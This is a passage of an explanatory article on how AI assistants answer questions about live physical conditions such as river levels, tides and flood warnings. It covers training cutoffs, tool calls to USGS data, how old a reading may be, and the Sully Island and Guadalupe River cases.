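# Answering questions about current physical conditions from live official data

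## How a language model can learn what is happening now

A current-condition question is one whose correct answer depends on the state of the physical world at or near the moment of asking. Examples are whether a river is in flood, whether a storm warning is in force, and whether the power is out on a given street. The answer is based on a reading, which is one measured value or official status with its place, time, unit and source. Gauges, weather stations and warning offices issue new readings throughout the day. People used to get them from the radio or a utility's phone line, and many now ask an AI assistant.

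Such an assistant runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes how probable each word or word fragment is as the next one. Software picks one of the probable fragments, adds it to the text and runs the program again, building the answer piece by piece. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts in training until the program predicts a huge body of existing text well. For example, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses the test phrase "In 1960 there", after which a model assigns a high probability to "was". The model learns to use the past tense here from the many similar sentences in its training text, without anyone programming in a rule.

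A model's memory is the information it can produce from its trained weights alone. That may be enough to describe how floods form, name the rivers of Ohio and date a famous flood on one of them. But the weights don't change after training ends, so they don't contain this morning's water level.

### The training cutoff and the missing date

The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training text contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification page, gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same month for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. In early December 2026, the training data of one of the strongest public models is therefore about five months out of date. No training schedule could keep a model current on the level of a river, which can rise several feet in an afternoon.

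The cutoff is also less sharply defined than a single month suggests. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored the answers against reference answers, and looked for dates at which the scores fell sharply. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell at September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024 and the model gave September 2021 when asked. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, perhaps because a first round of training ended at the earlier date and a later round used less data. *Dated Data* (2024) had already traced some of the mismatch between declared and measured cutoffs to the training text, which included duplicate pages that had not been fully removed and web archives whose contents did not match their dates.

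A model's answers about events after its cutoff matter more for current conditions. Pęzik and colleagues instructed every model to write "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer. After its last drop in score, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions. GPT-OSS-120B declined 32% and attempted the rest, and its average score for the period was 0.19 out of 2. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but they still work by computing probable next words, which they can do even for questions on which their training text contains nothing.

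A model also has no clock. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimated which year open models treat as the present by asking them directly and by finding the year at which they stop completing "In [year] there" with past-tense verbs. For instruction-trained models, both estimates were within a year of the end of the training data.

Applications therefore supply the date in the system prompt, a block of instructions that the software puts before the user's first message. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 has a slot for the current date and time. Anthropic's web and mobile apps use such a prompt in every conversation, but its API, the interface other companies use to build products, does not (Anthropic, *System prompts*). If a developer builds a flood assistant on the API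 and forgets to include the date, the model cannot determine whether a reading from 5 December is new or a year old.

A model given the date in its prompt may state the right year but still use verb tenses that imply a different one. In van Adrichem and colleagues' tests, a system prompt that named a new year changed the year the model stated in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by its verb tenses in only 1.7%. Those were open models, much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and a wrong tense matters less than a wrong water level. The time in the prompt also goes out of date as a conversation continues. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations with pauses between messages, and found that they often disregarded the elapsed time when choosing whether to look something up again, sometimes relying too much on earlier results and sometimes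 too little.

### Answering from memory

In an invented example, someone in the eastern United States asks at 9:30 a.m. on 5 December 2026, "Is the river at this bridge above flood stage?" Flood stage is the water level at which a river starts to endanger people or property, and forecasters set it separately for each gauge. Here it is 13 feet. The water usually stands near 5 feet but has reached 14.2 feet this morning, so the correct answer is yes.

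A model without search or tools receives the question, the system prompt and, if the developer included it, the date, none of which gives the river's current level. If the user names the bridge, the model may well know the usual level and perhaps the flood stage from its training data, since towns and newspapers write about both. It will then probably answer something like "The river normally runs around 5 feet there, well below flood stage." This is a stale-knowledge error, an answer that gives an outdated or typical value from memory as if it were the present one. The error is hard to spot because the answer would be right on most days.

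From memory, a model can still explain what flood stage is, give the 13-foot figure with a warning that it may have changed, name the agency that runs the gauge, and say that it does not know the current level. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces the prompt for Claude Fable 5 in English. For events that may have happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, the prompt similarly instructs the model to admit that it often cannot know and to direct the user to web search.

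### Searching web pages

A model with a search tool can write a query, such as the names of the river and the bridge followed by "water level today". Software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then writes an answer or another query. In Anthropic's *Web search tool*, each result includes a page's address, title and content, and a field for when the site was last updated. The answer links its claims to passages of up to 150 characters from the pages.

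Suppose the best result is a local newspaper article from the evening before that put the river at 11.8 feet and rising. An honest answer gives that figure with the hour it was measured and adds that the level may have passed 13 feet since. "No, it is at 11.8 feet" would misstate the evidence, even though the number is real and the citation correct. The last-update field helps little because it dates the page rather than the measurement, and in Anthropic's example it contains only a date, with no hour.

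The page a model reads may be a stored copy. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs its models' searches on a stored snapshot of the web by default, and OpenAI offers developers a cached mode as well as its default live one. A snapshot is good enough for finding a river's length, but whether it is good enough for the river's current level depends on when it was made.

Whether a model searches depends on how the question is worded. OpenAI lets the model decide based on the prompt. Anthropic says its models search for information that changes, such as prices and scores, and answer directly when asked about established facts. "Is the river above flood stage?" is clearly about the present, but "How deep is the water under this bridge?" could be mistaken for a question about a fixed geographical fact. Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search may fail to recognize questions that are only implicitly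 time-sensitive. Developers can make searching more likely with an instruction in the system prompt, and can restrict it to official sites with a list of permitted domains.

### Calling a data service

Many agencies run data services that let software request their readings or alerts. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) runs one that returns the most recent streamflow and gage height (the American term for water level) at its river gauges.

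A model gets data from a service through a tool call, a structured request to outside software. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the sequence. The developer first tells the model the tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. When a question fits that description, the model outputs a request in a fixed format. The developer's software, not the model, queries the service and sends the result back with the conversation so far. The model then writes its answer or makes another request.

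"This bridge" does not identify a gauge, so the application has to supply the user's location or the model has to ask for it. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* cautions that some models fill such a gap with a guess, and shows a request for New York after a bare "What's the weather?" Once the gauge is clear, the request for the invented river might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_river_level",
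  "input": {
    "station": "USGS-00000000",
    "parameter_code": "00065"
  }
}
```

The record that comes back follows the format that USGS documents, here with invented values and without the coordinates and internal identifiers:

```json
{
  "monitoring_location_id": "USGS-00000000",
  "parameter_code": "00065",
  "time": "2026-12-05T14:15:00+00:00",
  "value": "14.2",
  "unit_of_measure": "ft",
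  "approvals_status": ["Working"],
  "last_modified": "2026-12-05T14:21:40+00:00"
}
```

Code 00065 stands for gage height. The time is in UTC, so 14:15 is 9:15 a.m. at the bridge. The later time in the last line is when the database entry changed. "Working" means that USGS has not yet approved the value.

The record doesn't include flood stage, so the model needs a second lookup, to the body that sets flood stages, before it can use the 14.2-foot reading to answer the question. If that lookup returns 13 feet, the model can write: "Yes. The gauge at the bridge read 14.2 feet at 9:15 this morning, 1.2 feet above flood stage. The reading is not yet approved." In Anthropic's worked example, a weather lookup returns only "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy", so the model can't tell the user the time or source of the data. Calls can also fail or return the wrong station's data.

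The Model Context Protocol is a common open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it, according to Forkast's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. An agency that offers its data through the protocol can serve any assistant that supports it, without custom code for each one.

### Grounding

Assistants could look up the weather long before language models. *Spoken Language Dialogue Systems and Components*, a progress report from the late 1990s, describes JUPITER, a spoken weather system for North America that turned each question into a semantic frame, a form with fixed slots. The robot assistant in *Sustainable Cloud Services for Verbal Interaction with Embodied Agents* (2022) still relied on patterns, so "what's the weather in" followed by a city triggered a weather lookup. A program that fills in set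 sentences from a database cannot make up a temperature, but it also can't answer a question that fits none of its patterns, such as whether a horse trailer will get across before the water rises.

A language model can take that question as worded, but it can also write a number that no gauge recorded. The usual remedy is grounding, which means basing an answer on material fetched for that question rather than on memory. Microsoft uses the word in this sense for its web search, which retrieves current pages before the model generates its output. *Dynamic language understanding*, by Gribovskaya, Lazaridou and Kočiský of Google DeepMind, reported early evidence that models supplied with Google Search results outperformed models of similar or larger size that answered from memory. In a companion test on 14 years of dated news articles, adding new articles let systems adapt quickly to new events,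 but a system with an outdated underlying model still did worse than one with a retrained model.

A grounded answer can still be wrong. The gauge may be faulty, the page may be old, or the model may mix fetched data with memory in a single sentence. For example, the model might fetch the correct reading of 14.2 feet but, instead of looking up the flood stage, use a figure of 16 feet that it remembers from a neighbouring gauge. It would then wrongly answer "No, the river is below flood stage" and cite a genuine official reading.

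An error in the documentation could cause a similar problem. The USGS introductory guide at one point gives 00065 as the code for stream discharge, the volume of water flowing past, but 00065 is the code for gage height. If a developer copied that line into a tool description, the model's answers would be grounded in real data but would report a height as a flow.

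## Which questions need a live reading

An assistant does not need a gauge reading for every question about a river. Someone planning to visit the bridge in the invented example might ask all of the following, but only "Is the river above flood stage?" is about current conditions.

| Question | Kind of answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What is flood stage at this bridge? | Slowly changing fact | Memory, or a recent page from the body that sets it |
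| How high does the river usually stand in December? | Average | Many years of past readings |
| Will the river flood tonight? | Forecast | The newest forecast |
| When does the sun set at the bridge today? | Calculable quantity | Arithmetic from the date and the place |
| Is the river above flood stage? | Current condition | A reading from the last few minutes or hours |

One way to tell whether a question needs a live reading is to ask whether anyone could have written down the correct answer in advance. An almanac printed a year ago can give today's sunset and the river's usual December level. It would probably be right about who runs a large company, since chief executives tend to stay for years, and a web page from last week would show a recent change. But the almanac can't give the river's level at 9:30 this morning, because that depends on rain that fell after it was printed.

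An assistant also has to fetch the latest forecast, just as it would fetch a reading, because forecasters revise it as new readings come in. But a forecast of 14 feet by tonight is a prediction. If the assistant turns it into "the river is at 14 feet", it reports a level no gauge has measured.

Some readings are official decisions rather than instrument measurements. A storm warning is in force because a forecaster issued it and nobody has cancelled it, so checking whether it still stands requires the warning office's current list.

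The same question can also call for different kinds of answer. Someone who asks "How hot is Phoenix?" while planning a trip for next July wants the average July temperature, while someone about to go for a run wants a live reading.

### How soon answers change

In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) sorted questions into twelve classes by the expected time until the answer first changes: within an hour, a few hours, a day, a few days, a week, a few weeks, a month, a few months, a year, a few years, many years, and never. The chemical symbol for gold belongs in "never", while the name of the US president changes every few years.

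They also separated stationary questions, which stay in one class, from non-stationary ones, whose class depends on circumstances. Their example of a non-stationary question is "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" The answer can change within hours during the Games but doesn't change between them.

Piryani and colleagues' dataset, RecencyQA, began with 4,891 questions. A little over half came from three existing question sets, and a language model wrote the rest from short descriptions of events. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, then classified each question 13 times, and the class it chose most often became the label. Three other models voted on whether the question was stationary. If Llama's 13 answers varied, the researchers marked the question non-stationary whatever the vote. If Llama was unanimous but the vote was for non-stationary, they dropped the question. This left 4,031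 questions, 1,121 of them non-stationary.

This method treats variation in one model's answers as evidence that the rate of change varies, but Llama's answers may also have varied because a question was vague. To check the labels, six graduate students judged a sample of 240 questions. Three students judged each question, which came with a short description of the circumstances. Their majority judgment matched the dataset's class for 76% of the questions and its stationarity label for 78%.

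Piryani and colleagues then gave six open models the bare questions and asked for the class. Random guessing among twelve classes would score about 8%. The models scored between 24% and 52% in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and prompting style, and lower in the other three. The best was Google's Gemma 3 (27B), which scored 52% after seeing a few worked examples, or 79% if a neighbouring class also counted as correct. Since the students disagreed with about a quarter of the labels, some of the models' apparent errors may be labelling errors. The leading commercial models of late 2026 are much stronger than these six and may do better.

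In another test, which bears more directly on rivers, Piryani and colleagues attached two different descriptions of circumstances to the same non-stationary question, each calling for a different class. Given worked examples, Gemma 3 chose the right class for 47% of the first descriptions and 45% of the second, but got both right for only 15% of the questions. If its successes had been independent, it would have got both right about 21% of the time, which suggests that it often stuck to one class when the circumstances changed.

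A river level is non-stationary in this way. During a drought, the water at the bridge might fall an inch a day, and the answer to "Is the river above flood stage?" would stay "no" for weeks. In the invented example, the river passed flood stage overnight, and the answer changed to "yes". The answer to "How high is the river?" can change with every reading, whereas the answer about flood stage changes only when the water crosses 13 feet.

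An assistant that judges from the question alone that river levels change slowly will be wrong during a flood, when people most need the answer. Floods have no published calendar like the one that shows when the Olympic medal table will start to change, so the assistant can't rely on a schedule. It has to look up the level at least once to find out how fast it is changing, and how soon to look again depends on the result.

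### Average temperatures from memory

Models should remember averages better than any other weather figures, because averages change little and people write about them often. Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models* by asking 17 model configurations for the mean July air temperature from 1991 to 2020 at 15,395 points on land, spaced one degree of latitude and longitude apart. The models had no search or tools, and each configuration answered ten times per point. The researchers compared the mean of the ten answers with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a weather model.

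Most configurations had a root-mean-square error, a measure that gives large misses extra weight, of 3 to 6 °C. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best with 3.5 °C, and a model specialized in climate texts did worst with 10.2 °C. The results also depended heavily on altitude. GPT-5's error was 1.9 °C at points below 500 metres, where 60% of the points lay, but 11.7 °C between 2,500 and 3,000 metres.

Part of the mountain error may come from the test's design. The ERA5 figure represents a whole grid square, which can be more than 100 km across, while the town named in the prompt often lies in a valley. The error rose by 27% on average when Kuznetsov and colleagues left out the country, region and city and gave only coordinates. They think this is because training text links climates more strongly to place names than to coordinates.

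An error of 2 °C in a lowland average is small enough for someone deciding which clothes to pack. It says little about how well the same model could give today's temperature, which has two parts:

*today's temperature = usual temperature + today's departure from it*

Kuznetsov and colleagues measured only how well models recall the usual temperature. Any departure from it depends on this week's weather, which is newer than any model's training data. Newer models may recall averages better than GPT-5 did, but even a model that recalled them perfectly would be wrong during a heatwave by the full difference between the actual temperature and the average. The same is true of a river whose usual level was 5 feet and whose departure from that level on 5 December was 9.2 feet.

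### Old, typical and invented values

A stale-knowledge error can therefore be an old value, a typical value or an invented one. If the model's training text included news reports of a past flood at the bridge, the model might give that flood's peak as today's level. It might instead give the usual 5 feet, or a number that matches neither a past reading nor the average. An invented value isn't really out of date, since it was never true, but it belongs here because it also reaches the user as a plausible number presented as current.

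In a second question in the climate experiment, Kuznetsov and colleagues asked models how much the mean July temperature at each point had changed between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. According to ERA5, land points had warmed by 1.05 °C on average, with large differences between regions. Smaller models gave a typical value, about 0.8 °C, almost everywhere. GPT-5's answers averaged 0.96 °C, close to the true mean, but their variation from place to place had almost no correlation with the real pattern, so the local detail was invented.

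Outdated values are harder to detect in this experiment. If a model recalled a July average for 1961–1990, for example, which many older books and web pages would still give, the error would be about a degree or less, too small to pick out among errors of several degrees. The prompt also required the models to answer with only a number, so the experiment cannot show how often they would have admitted that they did not know.

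A developer testing an assistant can sort its wrong answers by comparing them with the gauge's archive. A number that matches a past peak is probably an old reading, one near the long-term average is probably a typical value, and one that fits neither is probably invented. The distinction matters because a typical value misleads people during a flood, while an old flood peak could cause needless alarm on a dry day. Users don't have the archive at hand, but they can ask when the measurement was made. A model answering from memory has no true answer, though it could make one up.

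### Tide tables and the actual water level

Tides are a difficult case for the definition because the sea level in a harbour is a physical condition that changes by the minute, but tide offices publish much of it years in advance. The pull of the moon and the sun makes the sea rise and fall. Scientists know the positions of both accurately enough to compute tides many years ahead, according to NOC Innovations' *How far ahead can the tide be predicted?*, a page from Britain's National Oceanography Centre.

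The calculation adds together many regular waves:

*h(t) = h₀ + A₁cos(ω₁t − φ₁) + A₂cos(ω₂t − φ₂) + …*

Here *h(t)* is the predicted height at time *t*, and *h₀* is the average level. Each cosine term stands for one regular influence of the moon or sun. Its speed *ω* follows from astronomy and is the same in every port. Its size *A* and timing *φ* differ between ports, and tide offices calculate them from past measurements at each gauge. In practice they also correct for slow changes in the moon's orbit.

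In most places the largest component of the tide repeats every 12 hours and 25 minutes, so two cycles take 24 hours and 50 minutes and high tide comes about 50 minutes later each day. But Admiralty, the UK Hydrographic Office's brand for tide data, warns that actual times differ markedly from this pattern as the tides go from springs (the large tides around new and full moon) to neaps (the small ones in between).

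NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, offers tide predictions for past, present and future dates at more than 3,000 places. Where a place's measurement record is too short for the full calculation, NOAA adjusts the high and low tides predicted for a neighbouring station. The UK Hydrographic Office's *ADMIRALTY Tidal Prediction Service* sells predictions for the current year and the next two.

"When is low tide here today?" doesn't need a live reading, because tide times can be calculated, but it does need a lookup or a real calculation. A model that answers from memory doesn't work through the formula, so it would have to remember one port's table for that particular day. HM Coastguard points out that a low tide at 11 a.m. on a Saturday will come at a different time in the following days, so a remembered time can be correct for another date and wrong for today.

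"How deep is the water here now?" does need a reading, because the weather also moves the sea:

*actual water level = predicted tide + effect of the weather*

According to NOC Innovations' *How does the weather impact tidal predictions?*, a 1 millibar fall in air pressure raises the sea by about 1 cm, although the pressure effect seldom exceeds 30 cm. Onshore wind raises the water further, and storms can send long waves down a coast. In the North Sea, such surges raise the water by 60 to 90 cm several times in a normal year. Wind also shifts the times of the tides and is the main cause of differences between predicted and actual high and low water, according to *Meteorological effects on tides* from LINZ, New Zealand's land information agency.

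Weather affects the accuracy of tide predictions more in some places than in others. According to NOAA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, wind can push the water at Baltimore, at the head of a long bay, one to two feet above or below the prediction. In the shallow bay at Galveston, Texas, the weather can bring the tide forward or delay it by an hour or more. NOAA lists an average difference of 27.1 feet between high and low water at Barry, in south Wales, so a foot either way matters far less there. A tide table can be good enough for a walk on the beach at Barry but can mislead a boat owner in Galveston.

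An assistant may find three different figures for the water level in the same harbour at the same hour. The tide prediction leaves out the weather. The storm surge forecast comes from computer models, which can forecast the combined level of tide and surge, according to NTSLF, the UK's national centre for sea level monitoring. The measured level is the only reading of the three, and most of NOAA's water level stations report it every six minutes, according to NOAA's *Tides & Currents Products*. An answer that gives a predicted height as the present one can be wrong even though it comes from an official source.

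### The Sully Island rescue

Sully Island lies off the coast near Barry, and a causeway connects it to the mainland at low tide. Early on 14 October 2025, two people walked over in the dark. Tangermann's *Two People Almost Drown After Asking ChatGPT When Low Tide Was* reports that one of them later told the news site WalesOnline that ChatGPT had given the time of low tide as 9:30 a.m. They tried to walk back at around 10 a.m., according to Scoop Upworthy's *ChatGPT told hikers to cross the river at high tide*, a less careful source that also supplies the date. Gordon Hadfield, a restaurant owner, saw them step into the rising water and shouted through a megaphone until they turned back.

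If low tide had come at 9:30, the causeway would have been near its driest at 10. The water was already over it, so low tide must have come much earlier. Neither account includes the question the pair typed or whether ChatGPT searched the web. The time could have come from another day's table, another port's table or no table. The day's tide table would very probably have prevented the mistake, since the weather rarely shifts the tide by hours on a coast with such a large range.

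Digital Watch's *AI can mislead on tides and outdoor safety* reports that maritime authorities afterwards advised people to get tide times and weather from official sources such as the UK Hydrographic Office and the Met Office, Britain's weather service. It adds that AI tools may misread tables or local data.

People also get stranded there when AI isn't involved. A health worker quoted by Scoop Upworthy put the number of such incidents at 10 to 20 a year. Bro Radio, a local station, reported one in which two women had checked the tide times and followed the safety advice of the RNLI, the British lifeboat charity. High tide was due at 8 p.m., but when they started back just before 5 p.m., the causeway was already under water. The lifeboat manager explained that the height of the tide matters as well as its time. A very high tide can cover the causeway sooner.

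The height was in the tide table too, but many people cannot work out what they need from one. Nation.Cymru describes a survey in which more than a quarter of respondents struggled with basic tide tables. Only a quarter could work out something more complex, such as when to return safely from an island that the tide cuts off. So it is reasonable to ask an assistant, "When do we have to start back?" To answer, the assistant needs that day's predicted tide times and heights for Barry and the water level at which the causeway floods. In a storm, it also needs the latest measured level.

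## How old a reading may be

A reading's age is the time between the measurement and when the user receives the answer. In the invented example, the gauge at the bridge measured 14.2 feet at 9:15 a.m. and the user asked at 9:30, so the reading was about 15 minutes old when the answer arrived. Whether that is too old depends on how fast the river is rising and how close it is to the level the user cares about.

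### What makes up the age

A USGS river gauge typically records the water level every 15 minutes, stores the values on site and sends them in once an hour. It can do both more often during a flood, and the values go online within minutes of arrival. Schedules vary by location. Gauges in New Jersey record every 5 to 15 minutes, according to USGS's *Current Water Data for New Jersey*. USGS cautions users of its latest-reading service that data from stations that can't transmit automatically may arrive late.

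NOAA's tide gauges are faster, with a reading every six minutes. Under a specification from NOAA (2006), each value was the average of 181 samples taken one second apart and centred on the recorded time, so the 9:00 value could not be calculated until 90 seconds after 9:00. NOAA also provides water levels every minute for tsunami warning.

A flood warning has no measuring interval, because forecasters issue it when conditions call for it, but it often includes a river level measured earlier. At 12:39 a.m. on 20 November, the US National Weather Service (2025) issued a flood warning for the Guadalupe River at Hunt, Texas, with a level of 7.7 feet measured at 12:20. The next statement was due by 6:45 that evening, so someone who read the warning just before then could have seen a level more than 18 hours old while the warning was still in force.

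Software between the agency and the user can make a reading older by caching it, which means keeping a copy and reusing it for a while. The National Weather Service designed its data service for caching, with content that expires according to how long that kind of information stays useful. Gekas, an unofficial guide for developers, suggests caching active alerts and the latest weather-station observations for 5 to 10 minutes.

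The model's delay is usually the smallest part of a reading's age. To simulate realistic conversations, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* assumes that a tool call takes about a second and that a model writes about 40 words per second. An assistant that runs several searches before answering takes longer.

For a river gauge on the ordinary hourly schedule, the parts add up as follows. The 5 minutes for publication and 1 minute for the model are assumptions.

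| Part of the age | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| From the last measurement to the transmission | 0 min | 15 min |
| Wait until the next transmission replaces it | 0 min | 60 min |
| Publication | 5 min | 5 min |
| Cached copy | 0 min | 10 min |
| Model | under 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | about 5 min | about 91 min |

If two people ask the same question a few minutes apart, one just before a gauge's new values go online and the other just after, they can get readings of very different ages. Neither can tell how old the reading is unless the answer includes the time of measurement.

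A reading's age is measured up to the time of the answer, but the river can keep changing after that. If the user reads the answer at 9:30 and reaches the bridge at 10:00, the 9:15 reading is 45 minutes old by then.

### The age tolerance

The age tolerance is the oldest a reading can be and still settle the question asked. It applies to a particular reading, whereas Piryani and colleagues' recency classes describe how soon the answer to a question tends to change.

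Suppose a gauge reads *m* feet below a danger level, such as flood stage, and the river can rise by at most *r* feet per hour. After a time *a*, the river can have risen by at most *r* × *a*. It must still be below the danger level as long as that rise is smaller than the margin:

*r × a < m, so a < m / r*

The age tolerance for the answer "below the level now" is therefore *m/r*. With a margin of 2 feet and a maximum rise of 1 foot per hour, a reading is good for 2 hours. At 5 feet per hour, the same reading is good for only 24 minutes. If the user needs the road to stay dry until they have crossed, the time until they cross counts against the tolerance too:

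*age + time until the user has crossed < m / r*

The newspaper article in the invented example put the river at 11.8 feet the evening before, 1.2 feet below flood stage. If the river could rise by half a foot per hour, it could have reached flood stage in less than two and a half hours, so by the next morning that figure could not show whether the river was still below it.

An old reading is acceptable when it is far from the threshold that matters. In July 2025, the National Weather Service's *Hydrologic Statement* (2025) for the Guadalupe at Victoria, Texas, gave a level of 11.9 feet that was 44 minutes old when the statement was issued. Flood stage there is 21 feet. The river was falling, and it would have had to rise by more than 12 feet per hour to reach flood stage in those 44 minutes.

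Someone who asks "How high is the river?" has no danger level in mind, so the margin is whatever error they can accept. If half a foot is acceptable and the level can change by 1 foot per hour, the reading can be up to 30 minutes old. An assistant that applies a one-hour limit to every question will reject some usable readings and accept some that are too old.

The formula is only as accurate as the value of *r*, which is easy to find for tides. If the tide follows a simple wave with range *R* and period *T*, the water rises fastest at half tide, at a rate of π*R*/*T*. At Barry, where the average range is 27.1 feet and the period is 12 hours 25 minutes, that rate is about 6.9 feet per hour. A reading 2 feet below the level at which a causeway floods would be usable for about 17 minutes at half tide, and for less time on a spring tide, when the range is larger. A gauge that reports every six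 minutes can supply readings that recent. Rivers in heavy rain have no equivalent of a tide table, so *r* is harder to find for them.

### The Guadalupe River on 4 July 2025

Early on 4 July 2025, extreme rain fell on the hills above Hunt, a small community on the upper Guadalupe River. *Revisiting Discharge Envelope Curves* (Bose, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flooding killed 137 people across several counties, including 27 at Camp Mystic, a riverside summer camp. The gauge at Hunt recorded the river's rise until the water destroyed it.

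The levels below come from Fox 4's *A deadly pattern*, which used USGS data, and Curtis (2025), *Challenges of the first mile and last mile of flood warning systems*. The time of the last reading comes from Morris (2025), *Monthly Hydrologic and Flood Stage Report*, the National Weather Service's record for the area. Flood stage at Hunt is 10 feet.

| Time | Level at Hunt | Average rise since the previous row |
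|---|---|---|
| 10:00 p.m., 3 July | 7.63 ft | |
| 1:15 a.m., 4 July | 7.69 ft | 0.02 ft per hour |
| 3:00 a.m. | 10.10 ft | 1.4 ft per hour |
| 4:05 a.m. | 22 ft | 11 ft per hour |
| 4:35 a.m. | 29.45 ft | 15 ft per hour |
| 5:10 a.m. | 37.52 ft | 14 ft per hour |

At 1:15 a.m. the river at Hunt was 2.31 feet below flood stage, and it reached flood stage 1 hour 45 minutes later. An assistant that took *r* from the previous three hours would have calculated a tolerance of about 125 hours, or five days. Even a seemingly cautious guess of 1 foot per hour gives 2 hours 19 minutes, which is also too long. A guess of 5 feet per hour gives 28 minutes, which would have been safe in this case.

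It would not have been safe further downstream. Curtis's chart shows the river at Comfort at 3.15 feet at 9:00 a.m., 12.37 feet at 9:15 and 25.30 feet at 9:30. Morris puts the crossing of flood stage at 9:20, so flood stage there must be higher than 12.37 feet, and the margin at 9:00 was more than 9 feet. At an assumed rise of 5 feet per hour, the 9:00 reading would have been usable for at least 1 hour 50 minutes, but the river crossed flood stage after 20 minutes. Even assuming 24 feet per hour, the equivalent of the 2 feet in 5 minutes that Bose and colleagues report at Hunt, the tolerance would have been at least 23 minutes. Between 9:15 and 9:30 the river at Comfort rose at about 52 feet per hour.

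The formula is valid, but it needs a true upper limit on *r*, and neither the recent trend nor the fastest rise measured upstream that morning provided one. A limit high enough to be safe reduces the allowable age to a few minutes, and on the ordinary schedule a reading is usually older than that before it reaches the user. At 4:05 a.m., when the river at Hunt was 12 feet above flood stage, a 91-minute-old reading would still have shown it below flood stage. Faster transmission during the flood would have reduced that error but not eliminated it.

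The evidence that *r* had changed came from outside the local gauge. The National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning at about 1:15 a.m., according to Fox 4, when the river at Hunt had barely risen. Bose and colleagues describe rain of more than an inch per hour over the headwaters by 1:00 a.m. and about four inches per hour by 3:00. The evidence was even clearer for Comfort, because the river upstream at Kerrville had crested at 37.48 feet at 6:45 a.m., more than two hours before the steep rise at Comfort began. Comfort's gauge could not register the flood until it arrived. Curtis describes the flood as a wedge of water five miles long, shallow at the front and about 40 feet deep behind.

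An assistant asked about a river in heavy rain should check the nearest gauge, but also active warnings, the forecast and upstream gauges. If these other checks show danger or fail, the assistant can report the nearest gauge's level and the time of the reading, but it can't use them to say that there is no danger now.

During a flood, an hour-old reading above flood stage is much more likely to still hold than an hour-old reading below it, because rivers usually fall more slowly than they rise. By the same argument as before, a reading can support the answer "still above" until it is *m/f* old, where *m* is now the height above flood stage and *f* is the fastest rate at which the river can fall. At Kerrville, according to Morris's times, the river took an hour to climb from flood stage to its crest and almost 12 hours to drop back below flood stage. At Comfort the climb took 1 hour 40 minutes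 and the fall more than 10 hours.

The Hunt gauge also shows that the "latest" reading can be hours old. Morris's record lists the gauge's final reading, 37.52 feet at 5:10 a.m., as the crest. Bose and colleagues point out that the water was still rising steadily when the gauge failed, so the true peak was probably higher. That day, USGS (2025) listed Hunt as its only gauge in the area not reporting, and said its crews could not reach the site. A service that returns the most recent observation would keep returning 37.52 feet, with the same time attached, until a newer value existed. By noon, that reading was almost seven hours old. An assistant that gave the number without the time would have described the river as being at its record height all day.

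USGS advises looking at a series of readings rather than a single one, because faulty equipment can briefly produce wrong values. A series also shows whether the river is rising and whether the readings have stopped.

Developers can't dismiss the 2025 flood as a freak event, because the Guadalupe flooded again on 16 July 2026. It reached as much as 37 feet at Comfort, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), higher than the 35.64 feet Morris records there in 2025.

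Warnings don't fit the formula, because there is no margin to measure. A list with no warning at 2:00 a.m. doesn't show whether a forecaster will issue one at 2:01. The tolerance then depends on how long a user can safely go without seeing a new warning. Curtis counts 14 flash flood warnings between 1:14 and 10:46 a.m. on 4 July. During that period, a ten-minute-old copy of the full list would have lacked a new warning up to about a quarter of the time. A ten-minute delay is harmless on a dry day, but a flood assistant could reasonably skip the cache for alerts.

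### Whether models look again

In a conversation, a reading also ages between messages. A user may ask about the river at 9:30 and then ask at noon whether the road is open. The 9:15 reading is still in the model's input, and the model can either reuse it or make a new tool call.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* tests this decision with a dataset called TicToc. Researchers at the University of Maryland and the company RELAI.ai first published the paper in October 2025 and have since revised it. They wrote 76 scenarios, each a kind of service that an assistant might consult, and sorted them by how fast the information changes: 29 slow, 25 medium and 22 fast. They wrote sample conversations for each scenario by hand, and OpenAI's GPT-4o generated more in the same style. In each conversation, the model has already fetched some information, and the user's last message asks a question that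 this information could answer. For example, the user might ask for the same value again or for a comparison of two values fetched earlier. GPT-4.1 and then the researchers removed faulty conversations, leaving 1,864.

The researchers then made three versions of each conversation that differed only in the pause before the last question. The average pause depended on the scenario:

| Speed of change | Example | Short pause | Medium pause | Long pause |
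|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Medium | Measured tide height | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast | Live weather sensor | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged each version, choosing a new tool call, a direct answer, or a hesitant lean towards either. The researchers scored these choices from 0 for a direct answer to 3 for a tool call, averaged them, and dropped the versions whose average fell in the uncertain middle, which left 3,016 of 5,592. The paper also gives a count for each side, but the passage reverses the scale, so it isn't clear which count belongs to which side.

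The score, which the paper calls the normalized alignment rate, gives the two sides equal weight:

*NAR = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]*

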